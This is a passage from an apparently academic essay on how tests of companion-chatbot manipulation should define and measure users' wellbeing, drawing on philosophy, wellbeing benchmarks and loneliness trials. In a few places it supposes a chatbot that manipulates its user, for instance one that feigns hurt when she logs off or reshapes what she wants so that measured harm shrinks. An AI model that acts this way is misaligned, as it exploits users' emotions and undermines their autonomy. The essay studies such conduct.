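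A model that applies this test usually has to predict what the user would endorse, since it can't have her reflect at length during a conversation. That prediction depends partly on the model's training. The test's clauses can also conflict, as they do in Mara's case. She once said that she wanted more close friends, which counts against her reliance on the chatbot, but she has since withdrawn the wish and might endorse her evenings on reflection. The constitution describes fostering isolation as something people generally recognise as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. The warning about isolation applies to Mara whether or not she would agree with it, so here the constitution relies partly on a general view of what is good for people.

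A section added in October 2025 to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. A model can follow this rule without predicting what Mara would conclude after reflection, because OpenAI has already made the judgement about isolation for everyone.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors question the search for the right preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, and that a ranking of options leaves out much of what those values mean. Some values may also be incommensurable, with no common scale for trading one off against another. If Mara values both loyalty to her friends and a calm evening at home, reflection may leave her with good reasons for each but no ranking, in which case a model that reported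 her idealized preference would have invented it.

They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) similarly looks to fair deliberation in society for the principles that should govern assistants. It holds that relationships with assistants should benefit people and preserve their autonomy, and should not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement. A companion chatbot that pretends to be hurt whenever Mara logs off could fail such a standard without anyone having to work out what an ideal Mara would prefer. But those who negotiate the standard must still decide which entanglements are unwarranted, and they may rule out the one Mara likes.

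## Objective lists and capabilities

The people who negotiate such a standard could start from things that are good for everyone, such as friendship, whether or not a particular user wants them. Mara now sees her friends once a month instead of four times, so a tester who judges by friendship can say that the chatbot has harmed her without asking whether she minds.

Parfit gave objective-list theories their usual name in 1984, when he divided theories of wellbeing into three kinds. On hedonist theories, a life goes well for a person to the extent that it feels good. On desire theories, it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On objective-list theories, some things are good for her and others bad, regardless of what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls this division standard. The Happier Lives Institute notes that it leaves out a fourth view,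 that wellbeing is a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall.

The legal philosopher John Finnis listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. James Griffin's list has accomplishment, autonomy and liberty, understanding, enjoyment, and deep personal relations. Both include friendship, but Griffin's list also has enjoyment and leaves out religion. If a chatbot caused a man to lose all interest in God, he would lose one of Finnis's basic goods but nothing that Griffin lists by name.

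Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, meaning things people are actually able to do and be. They cover staying alive, being healthy, being safe from assault, using one's senses and mind, forming emotional attachments, planning one's own life, belonging with other people, living in contact with animals and nature, playing, and having some say over one's surroundings. Someone who fasts has the capability to be well fed but chooses not to use it, whereas a starving person lacks it.

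### What a list offers a manipulation test

A companion chatbot can't change whether friendship is on the objective list, even if it changes what Mara wants, how she rates it and perhaps what she would conclude after reflection. If W is the number of times she meets her friends, the chatbot has harmed her by the same amount whether the tester asks in January or in April. A charming chatbot would also get the same verdict as a clumsy one if both caused their users to lose the same number of friends.

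But a list doesn't include weights. Mara has lost time with friends and gained pleasant evenings, and both count on Griffin's list, so the tester has to decide how many pleasant evenings make up for a missed dinner. The verdict also ought to change if Mara had tried both lives for a year, with full knowledge of how the chatbot worked, and decided that large dinners had never suited her, but the tester would still report the same loss. He would then be a strong paternalist, because he would be treating her aim itself as mistaken.

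### The objection from alienation

Railton argued in 1986 that a person's good must be something that would engage her, at least if she were rational and well informed. He called a conception of her good that failed this test intolerably alienated. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, uses cats to illustrate the rival view, subjectivism, on which some things are good for us because of our attitudes towards them. Having a cat is good for someone who loves cats. Subjectivists wouldn't recommend a cat to someone who hates them, though they disagree about whether having one is bad for her or not having one is good for her.

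Defenders of lists can point to depression. A depressed man may feel nothing when his children visit, but few people would conclude that their company has stopped being good for him. His indifference is part of what has gone wrong with him. A tester might say the same of Mara's indifference to her friends, but he would need evidence that something had gone wrong with her, beyond the fact that she no longer cares about an item on his list.

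Hybrid theories are meant to keep the objective list while avoiding the alienation. Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be having things such as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. On a hybrid theory, something benefits a person only if it is worth having and she values it, so friendship doesn't benefit someone who doesn't value it.

In a simple version, the tester multiplies how much of an item Mara has by how much she values it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose she valued her friends at 1 in January and 0.5 in April, matching the fall in her score for life with friends from 8 to 4. The result depends on whether he uses her January or her April valuation.

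| Attitude used | W(without) | W(with) | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's, for both lives | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Loss of 3 |
| April's, for both lives | 4 × ½ = 2 | 1 × ½ = ½ | Loss of 1½ |
| For each life, the one she has in that life | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × ½ = ½ | Loss of 3½ |

If we use her attitude in April, the problem of altered preferences returns. The chatbot has halved the harm by halving her interest in her friends, and it could reduce the harm to zero by ending that interest. But it can't turn the loss into a gain this way, which it could do when W was simply her April preferences. To do that, it would have to give her something else on the list that she values, such as enjoyment.

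The third row fits the comparative definition of harm best, because that definition compares two whole lives, including what Mara cares about in each. The chatbot also no longer benefits from her loss of interest, which now adds to the harm. A defender can say that this avoids alienation because she would value the dinners in the life where she has them, but in April she doesn't want that life. The tester is telling her that she is worse off partly because she no longer minds missing the dinners. He would not say this if she had lost interest in slot machines, because they are on nobody's list. So the hybrid resists manipulation only where the list, rather than Mara, determines which changes in what she cares about count against the chatbot.

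### The capability model of assistance

London and Heidari use a list for a more limited purpose. In their model of AI assistance, Nussbaum's ten capabilities set a minimum that everyone is entitled to. Above that minimum, what is good for a person depends on her own life plan.

The model starts from what a person can do with what she has. Let x be her resources, which include any AI system she can use, c her own characteristics, such as her health and skills, and s the conditions of her society. If she uses her resources in a way f, the result is a combination of activities and states

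b = f(x; s, c).

For example, an older woman reads novels if her eyesight is good enough, her town has a library and she goes there. Q is the set of combinations open to her, and Q\* contains those that keep her above the minimum on every basic capability. Her considered values are written v, which London and Heidari distinguish from passing preferences. For each combination, v gives a separate rating on each of her life goals, such as work and family, without reducing the ratings to one number. M is the set of her best available combinations, meaning that no other available combination beats them on one goal while at least matching them on the rest.

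An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. It doesn't empty Q\*, so she can still live above the minimum.
2. For every life that was in M, she still has one open to her that is at least as good by her own values.

To benefit her meaningfully, the system must improve either her basic capabilities or the best lives open to her, as judged by v. A smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone gives most users only a weak benefit. A program that lets the owner of a small business build a website she couldn't otherwise afford may advance her life plan.

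London and Heidari also use the model to separate justified from unjustified paternalism. In one example, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one of them, distracted, steps onto the wrong train and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because the friend knows where he wants to go, he is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off harms him less than taking the wrong train would. If any of these conditions fails, the interference is unjustified. Their main example is an older person whose relative, worried about her health and safety, installs a system that monitors her and reports back. If she values her privacy more than her safety, the system serves the relative's idea of what is good for her.

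By these conditions, the company acted wrongly when it retrained Mara's chatbot to end conversations after half an hour. It had time to show her the figures on her friendships and let her decide. London and Heidari allow restrictions that people arrange for themselves, such as software that a person installs while sober to stop himself from sending messages when drunk, so Mara could have asked for a half-hour limit in January.

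It is less clear whether the chatbot itself harmed her. Under the model, harm depends on what she can do, not on what she does, so if her friends would still welcome her, she has the same lives open to her as before and has chosen a different one. This respects her choice, but it also means that a chatbot that talked her out of using a freedom she still has would not count as having harmed her. If her friends have stopped inviting her, the evenings she had in January are no longer available. That loss breaks the second condition by her January values, unless some other life open to her is as good, but it may not by her April values, because the life she now prefers is still open to her. London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changes in it to later work, so the model doesn't specify which values to use.

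### Pragmatic subjectivism

A tester who was sure his list was correct might still be wrong to apply it to Mara. Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue in *Well-Being Policy* that, out of respect for persons, governments trying to promote wellbeing must not assume any theory of it, even a subjectivist one. Under this view, pragmatic subjectivism, policy should promote what the people it is meant to benefit see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians.

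The view allows that an objective list might be true. A civil servant may privately believe that a life without music is impoverished and still have no right to act on that belief towards a citizen who disagrees. Haybron and Tiberius go by a person's "personal welfare values", the values she herself sees as bearing on her wellbeing, rather than simply deferring to her preferences. If Mara thinks close friendship is part of a good life for her, that counts for more than a wish to stay in one evening.

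One objection is that nobody can give advice about wellbeing while staying neutral on what it is. If people's values are only evidence of what is good for them, we need a theory of wellbeing to judge how reliable that evidence is. This is a problem for a policymaker who claims to know that a policy will make people better off. It is less of a problem for one who follows people's values because their lives are their own, but that policymaker can't promise that the policy will improve those lives.

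The argument from respect applies well to a company whose general-purpose assistant serves millions of people with conflicting ideas of a good life. *Positive Alignment*, whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly calls for AI that supports "user-authored" flourishing. It contrasts guidance that users consent to with goals that others define or enforce for them. Some users may want a system that follows instructions, while others may want one that holds them to their long-term aims.

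Users can usually leave a company's product more easily than citizens can leave a country, so a church may reasonably offer a chatbot with a Christian idea of the good life to people who choose it for that reason. But a companion chatbot talks with its users every evening, which a government doesn't normally do with its citizens, and it may have helped to form the values its maker then defers to. A company that profits from these conversations also has a motive to ask Mara about her values in April rather than January.

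Pragmatic subjectivism is a weaker objection to a researcher who only publishes a score, but it becomes stronger once a company trains its system to raise that score. The researcher could prepare for this by asking each participant at the start which goods matter to her and scoring her by those. W would then differ between participants, which would make averages harder to interpret, and he would still have to decide what to do when a participant's values changed during the study.

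### Benchmarks built on lists of human goods

Some researchers have already turned lists into AI benchmarks. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The technology company Gloo directed the research. The first six dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability as a means of sustaining them. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing, not a principal part of it. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a separate dimension, citing a finding by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, that active churchgoers tend to flourish more broadly.

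The benchmark has 1,229 questions. Roughly seven in ten have a set correct answer, on matters such as anatomy or the most important prayer in Judaism. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to tell whether one is isolating oneself too much, and a language model grades the replies while playing an expert in each dimension. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100. The average score was 35 for faith and 81 for finances. The decision to include faith lowered o3's overall score from 78 to 72.

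The grading also gives a reply credit for being persuasive, for exhorting the reader in line with clear values, and for strongly encouraging the user to act in line with the dimension being graded. These are small parts of the total score, and a reply that promotes harmful behaviour loses all credit. Still, a test of manipulation could hardly reward persuading people towards items on the tester's own list.

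A later version shows how much the scores depend on the standard. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) revised the questions, then graded 20 models twice on the revised set, combining scores the same way each time. One grading used general criteria, and the other used Christian criteria and judges assigned the roles of Christian experts.

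| Average score | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |
| All seven dimensions | 78 | 61 |

Advice to forgive a friend for the sake of one's own healing, perhaps with the help of a journal or a therapist, did well under the general criteria but scored lower under the Christian criteria than advice that cited Scripture and suggested prayer. The models' ranking also changed. Grok 4 tied for first under the general criteria with 85 but scored 63 under the Christian criteria, behind a Qwen model that scored 83 and 70 respectively. Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models default to a secular outlook that values autonomy and therapeutic language. They don't claim that their own criteria are neutral, and they are right that the general criteria aren't neutral either.

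Another response is to let more people contribute criteria. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, invited experts and organisations to propose criteria and combined 26 benchmarks, including Gloo's, into 809 measures of good or bad behaviour. One language model plays a user for up to six turns, and another judges whether the behaviour occurred. Ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviours only 16.3% of the time and often did a student's work for them. Human experts checked a sample of the judgements, and in 83.3% of cases a majority of them agreed with the judge that the behaviour had or had not occurred, but this doesn't show whether the behaviour was bad for the user.

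In one scenario, a simulated learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course. She asks the model to choose, presses for a direct answer and mentions the enrolment deadline. To pass, the model must still invite her to weigh the options by her own interests, not just compare the courses. This suits a learner who wants to make her own decisions, but if she has decided to let the model choose, the test rewards it for not doing as she asked, in the name of her agency. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that no definitive list of human outcomes is attainable, and they publish their criteria so that others can contest them.

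These benchmarks grade what models write without measuring how people's lives go. A chatbot could earn full marks for telling Mara to ring a friend, even if she stays in that night and talks to the chatbot instead. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish on a model's advice would require following them over time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' wellbeing, proposes contacting consenting users again days or weeks later and measuring how they are doing with established psychological questionnaires.

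## Loneliness and wellbeing scales in studies of companion chatbots

Several groups of researchers have already asked people to talk to a chatbot for days or weeks, or to stop using one, and then compared their scores on wellbeing scales. In such a study, Mara would answer the questions herself but have no say in which questions the scale contains or how much each answer counts.

### What the questionnaires ask

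The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI study *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the first four scales below and printed their items. The fifth, from 1985, is a common measure of life satisfaction.

| Scale | Sample item | Scoring | What gives a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short form (8 items) | "I lack companionship" | Average of answers from 1 (never) to 4 (often) | Feeling alone or left out |
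| Lubben Social Network Scale (6 items) | How many friends one could call on for help | Average of answers from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) | Having few relatives and friends to see, confide in or rely on |
| Emotional dependence (5 items) | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" | Average of answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Needing the chatbot, or suffering when it is unavailable |
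| Problematic use (11 items) | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | Average of answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | Heavy or compulsive use, and what it costs |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale (5 items) | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | Sum of answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Judging that one's life falls short |

The UCLA scale measures a feeling, so a widow who sees her children every day can score as lonely and a hermit as content. (The full version has 20 items, so Mara's score could range from 20 to 80.) Personality also affects the score. One of the eight items in the short form is "I am an outgoing person", and a low answer raises the loneliness score. A contented introvert who answers "never" to it and gives the least lonely answer to the other seven scores 1.375, while an equally contented extrovert scores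 1.

The Lubben scale counts people but doesn't measure how the respondent feels about them, so it works like an objective list theory of wellbeing with only one kind of good on its list. A woman with no friends and one devoted sister, whom she sees, confides in and can call on for help, scores 0.5 out of 5 even if she wants no one else.

Chatbots make some of the items ambiguous. If Mara reads "I can find companionship when I want it" and thinks of the chatbot, she can answer "often", and her loneliness score improves. Her score can also improve because she has stopped wanting company and no longer feels left out, in which case the scale counts wanting less company as a benefit. The Lubben scale is harder to influence in this way, but its questions also cover online friends, and someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend might include it.

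Life satisfaction comes closest to the "as judged by themselves" standard, because the respondent decides what her ideal life is. This also means that a chatbot could raise her score by changing only her ideal.

### Whether people's liking agreed with their scores

Companion chatbots have done best in short studies. De Freitas and co-authors, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), ran experiments because most earlier evidence came from interviews with people who had already chosen to use such apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that talking to a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People's loneliness scores also improved more than they had expected from using the companion. Even the longitudinal experiment lasted only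 a week.

A two-week trial gave a less favourable result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students each day either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The comparison may have favoured the human partners, though. The students had met briefly face to face beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out.

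In the four-week MIT and OpenAI trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of the participant's choice. Across all groups, loneliness fell slightly, and so did contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so both changes may have had other causes, such as holidays or the season.

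In one of the randomised comparisons, at equal daily use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Judging whether personal conversations were good for them requires deciding which scale matters more.

The time people spent with ChatGPT gives a rough idea of how much they liked it. They talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and to the text version for 4.4. At equal amounts of use, people with the engaging voice were also slightly less lonely and less dependent, so the version people seemed to like more also had better scores. The pattern reversed when Fang and colleagues compared individuals. Those who talked for longer tended to end up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and those who saw the chatbot as a friend also socialised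 less and scored higher on dependence. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked or how they saw the chatbot. Someone who quarrelled with her friends in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how friendly the chatbot was. They made five versions of one model with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, disclosed things about "itself" and showed an interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

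On 100-point scales, participants rated the versions that sought a relationship 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the versions that avoided one. But the lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Over the same month, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. When the study finished, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot.

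These preferences did not show up in the wellbeing scores. Kirk and colleagues gave participants the UCLA and Lubben scales and questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) and no significant difference to social health (0.04). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average, so it can be used to compare questionnaires with different units. People assigned to talk about their feelings, who had liked the chatbot more at first, ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (0.06 standard deviations lower).

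In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, participants' own judgments of whether the advice had made them feel better agreed with their scores on the wellbeing scales. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The advice group's wellbeing was slightly lower than the control group's straight after the conversation, but there was no difference by the follow-up. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

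Within each group, people who followed the advice rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale and improved more in wellbeing than those who didn't. Following advice may itself help, even when the advice is about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people who were already prepared to change something may have been more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the most common ones in their browsers. More than four-fifths used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, reported more social support (0.10) and saw people in person more often (0.18). Some had asked relatives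 for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of the chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

However, neither their mood nor their general wellbeing changed significantly. A tester who used the loneliness scale as W would conclude from Zhao and colleagues' result that everyday AI use does a little harm, but one who used the wellbeing scale would find no harm. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. The participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers expected. More of the one-day group also dropped out (26%, against 14%).

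### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose a trial of a companion chatbot finds that loneliness improves by 0.3 standard deviations and contact with other people falls by 0.4. These figures are invented, but they move in the same directions as Mara's. If the tester gives loneliness a weight of w and contact the rest, the change in wellbeing is

ΔW = 0.3w − 0.4(1 − w).

With equal weights, this comes to 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so the chatbot has done net harm. With 60% of the weight on loneliness, it comes to 0.18 − 0.16 = +0.02, so the chatbot has done net good. Both testers have the same data and differ only in their weights. The verdict changes when the weight on loneliness passes four-sevenths, or about 57%.

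Even with equal weights, the result depends on the units. Suppose the fall in contact was two meetings a month, in a sample where the standard deviation was five meetings. That gives the 0.4 in the formula. If the tester had recruited a more varied group, including both very isolated and very sociable people, the standard deviation might have been ten, and the same two meetings would count as 0.2. Equal weights would then give 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05. The tester's choice of volunteers would have changed the result from a net harm to a net benefit, even though the chatbot reduced contact by the same amount.

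Researchers can also set the weights by factor analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together into one score. Kirk and colleagues used it to merge the UCLA and Lubben items into "social health", and Luettgau and colleagues used it to combine ten questionnaires into a single measure of wellbeing. This prevents researchers from choosing weights to suit themselves, but the weights reflect how items correlate, not how much they matter to anyone. Lonely people usually have fewer friends, so it makes sense for the UCLA and Lubben scales to end up in one factor. But a companion chatbot might make people feel less lonely while they saw less of their friends. Little change in the combined score could then hide two large changes in opposite directions.

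A tester could avoid some of this by publishing the two results separately and stating the weight at which the verdict would change. Readers who give loneliness more than 57% of the weight would then know that the hypothetical chatbot passes by their standard. But a company that wants to train its model on the result needs one number, so someone must still choose the weights.

### What statistical validation leaves out

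Before using a scale, psychologists check that its items correlate with one another and that its scores relate to other measures as expected, a process called construct validation. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) accept this method in principle but argue that in practice researchers rely on correlations and neglect the question of what wellbeing is.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale is one example. Its creators found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers, which suggested that the five items measured one thing. They also compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with interview-based ratings of how active they had remained and how far they directed their own learning. The correlation was 0.43, which is adequate by the standards of the field. But someone had to decide beforehand that staying active and directing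 one's own learning are signs of a good old age.

Alexandrova and Haybron also imagine two measures, A and B, that both correlate with money, health, relationships and work. Relationships matter more than money according to A, and less according to B. Researchers could find both patterns plausible and declare both measures valid, although only one may be right. Similarly, in real surveys, people's overall evaluations of their lives track material prosperity more closely, while their reported feelings track things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Some researchers prefer the evaluations because they respond more to income and good government. But if hedonism is true, the better conclusion may be that wellbeing depends less on those circumstances than people suppose.

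A scale can also leave out what matters most. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), one of the ten questionnaires in Luettgau and colleagues' score, measures whether people feel alert, attentive, proud and so on. Its creators started from a long list of English mood words and dropped those that added little statistically. According to Alexandrova and Haybron, these included joy, sadness, tranquillity and stress. If a chatbot made Mara calmer but no more alert, the PANAS might show no benefit.

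Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also check a scale's normative validity, meaning how well it reflects what is important about the thing it measures. They suggest starting with a brief discussion in each validation article, without requiring scientists to settle the philosophy of wellbeing. It should count against a measure if no theory of wellbeing treats what it measures as important. The loneliness scale passes this test easily, since hedonists care about painful feelings and most people want to avoid loneliness. The test is harder to pass for a scale that counts friends, at least for people who don't want more friends.

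### Attachment and dependence

Normative validity matters most for the dependence scales, because a high score on them is supposed to be bad in itself. A questionnaire for dog owners might include the items "I would feel empty if I lost my dog" and "I need my dog to be there when I come home". The answers would probably correlate, and the scores would predict how much time people spent with their dogs and how they grieved. The scale could pass every statistical test without showing that loving a dog is bad for anyone.

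Some studies come close to assuming that emotional attachment to a chatbot is bad for the user. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) ended with a survey that listed "I developed an emotional attachment towards AI" alongside losing autonomy and having problems with other people. The survey then asked participants which areas designers should focus on to reduce users' dependency. It also asked for reasons, so a participant who was happy with her attachment could explain this in her own words, but the question about designers already presupposed that dependency should be reduced.

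The problematic-use items that Fang and colleagues published are of different kinds. Someone who has tried to cut down and failed has fallen short of her own aim, so counting this against the chatbot isn't paternalistic. Losing sleep is bad by almost any standard. But another item is "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety", and a psychologist would call ringing a friend for the same reason social support. Another is about spending progressively more time on the chatbot, which most people also do with a new hobby they enjoy. A tester could report the items on failed attempts to cut down and lost sleep separately from the others, and check whether the verdict depends on combining them.

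Attachment to a chatbot may still be riskier than attachment to a friend or a dog. The company can change the chatbot's personality overnight, raise the price or close the service, and Kirk and colleagues mention reports of users distressed by outages and adjustments. The company also has a commercial reason to make the user need the chatbot. These risks give testers good reason to ask about attachment and look for harm it may lead to, but they don't show that every attached user is already worse off.

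Kirk and colleagues looked for dependence in a way that relies more on the user's own judgement. They acknowledge that growing attachment needn't be a concern, since in human relationships it often deepens as the novelty fades. They therefore compared changes in how much participants liked the chatbot with changes in how sad participants felt when conversations ended, which they used as a sign of wanting it. Both increased in 45.2% of participants and declined in 18.1%. A further 13.8% liked the chatbot more without coming to want it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of the relationship-avoiding ones.

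A person who seeks out something she enjoys less and less has some reason of her own to worry, whatever a researcher thinks of chatbots. The measure is still imperfect, because sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, and people can feel sad when something ends even if they would not choose to continue it. The measure would also miss a user like Mara, whose liking and wanting have both grown.

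### The case for fixed scales

Fixed scales let researchers compare studies. Fang, Kirk and Zhao all used versions of the UCLA and Lubben scales, with different people and different chatbots. In two of the trials, weeks of conversation with a chatbot did little to relieve loneliness, and in the third, giving up AI relieved it slightly. If each team had written its own questions, readers couldn't tell whether the results differed because of the chatbots or the wording.

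These scales also expose the researchers' values to criticism. When the items are published, critics can remove one they object to, such as the one about outgoing people or the one about relieving anxiety, and recalculate the result. If a researcher simply judges that a chatbot is bad for people, critics can only disagree, as Skwire did with Akerlof and Shiller's opinion of velvet-lined caskets.

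Researchers who also preregister a study, by publishing their outcomes and planned analysis before they collect the data, can't choose whichever standard produces the verdict they want. Fang and colleagues named their four scales in advance. Zhao and colleagues preregistered loneliness as a main outcome. They later switched to a different statistical model, but they disclosed the change and reported that the original kind of analysis gave similar results. A tester who picks W after seeing Mara's numbers can reach whichever verdict he wants about the chatbot. Picking W beforehand prevents this, though he may still pick a bad standard.

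These are strong reasons to prefer fixed scales to a researcher's impressions. They address the suspicion that he has rigged the test, but not the complaint that the decision belongs to Mara. If a preregistered scale leaves out what she cares about, the omission recurs in every study that uses the scale. In the 3:16 AM interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova criticises the "undemocratic and simplistic" ideology of a social planner in wellbeing science.

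### Questionnaires that respondents write themselves

Medical researchers have developed instruments that let patients supply some of the items or weights. The researchers wanted to know whether a treatment had improved what each patient cared about, which might be walking for one and singing in a choir for another.

In the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL), an interviewer asks the respondent to name the five areas of life that matter most to her and to rate how each is going from 0 to 100. The interviewer then works out how much weight she gives each area, either from her ratings of a series of imaginary lives or, in a shorter version, from how she adjusts five coloured segments on a disc. Her score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

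Suppose that in January Mara gives friendship 40% of the weight and rates it 50, which contributes 20 points. Her other four areas contribute 36, for a total of 56. In April she rates friendship 20, which contributes 8 points, and her other ratings are unchanged, so her total is 44. By her own standard, the chatbot has lowered her score by 12 points. But if the interviewer asks her in April to choose her areas again, she may replace friendship with quiet evenings, give them the same weight and rate them 90. Her total is then 72, a gain of 16 since January. Researchers call such a change in the respondent's own standards a response shift. In medicine it can be a sign that a patient has come to terms with an illness, but it may also be the effect that a test of manipulation is trying to detect.

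In the Patient-Generated Index, a patient lists up to five areas of life that her condition affects, adds a sixth for everything else, and rates each one. She then divides a fixed number of points among the areas she would most like to improve, and these points become the weights. A tester could ask about the chatbot instead of a condition. But the points measure what Mara wants to improve, so she might give friendship none in April, and the score would then leave out the loss of her friends.

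Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 to evaluate mental health programmes, starts from goals. For each goal, the person and her therapist agree beforehand what would count as the expected result (scored 0), as better (+1 or +2) and as worse (−1 or −2). If xᵢ is the result for goal i and wᵢ is its weight, the overall score is

T = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √[(1 − ρ) Σwᵢ² + ρ (Σwᵢ)²],

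where ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually 0.3. A person who does exactly as well as expected scores 50. If Mara sets two equally weighted goals in January, seeing her friends more and going to bed by midnight, and ends up with −2 on the first and +1 on the second, she scores about 44. If she had set only the goal about sleep, she would have scored 60.

These instruments capture differences between people that fixed scales miss, but using them would be time-consuming. If a SEIQoL interview took twenty minutes, interviewing Kirk's 2,028 participants before and after the trial would take about 1,350 hours. Average scores would also be hard to interpret, because they would combine ratings of different things, such as one person's garden and another's marriage. People who set easy goals will score higher than people who set hard ones, so a company that ran its own test could encourage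 users to aim low. Respondents also can't report harms they haven't noticed. If someone doesn't list sleep among her five areas, her score won't show that she has lost an hour of sleep a night.

A simpler compromise would keep the published scales and let participants choose the weights. Before the first conversation, each participant would divide 100 points between feeling less lonely and seeing more of other people. With the invented results above, someone who gave 70 points to seeing people would have a net loss of 0.19 (0.09 − 0.28), while someone who gave 80 points to feeling less lonely would have a net gain of 0.16 (0.24 − 0.08). The researchers could then report how many participants were worse off according to their own weights, and other teams could still compare the underlying scores.

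The researchers would still have chosen which two things people weigh, and they would need people whose weights no chatbot had yet influenced. Such people are becoming harder to find. A third of Kirk's participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial.

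## Users who approve of harmful validation

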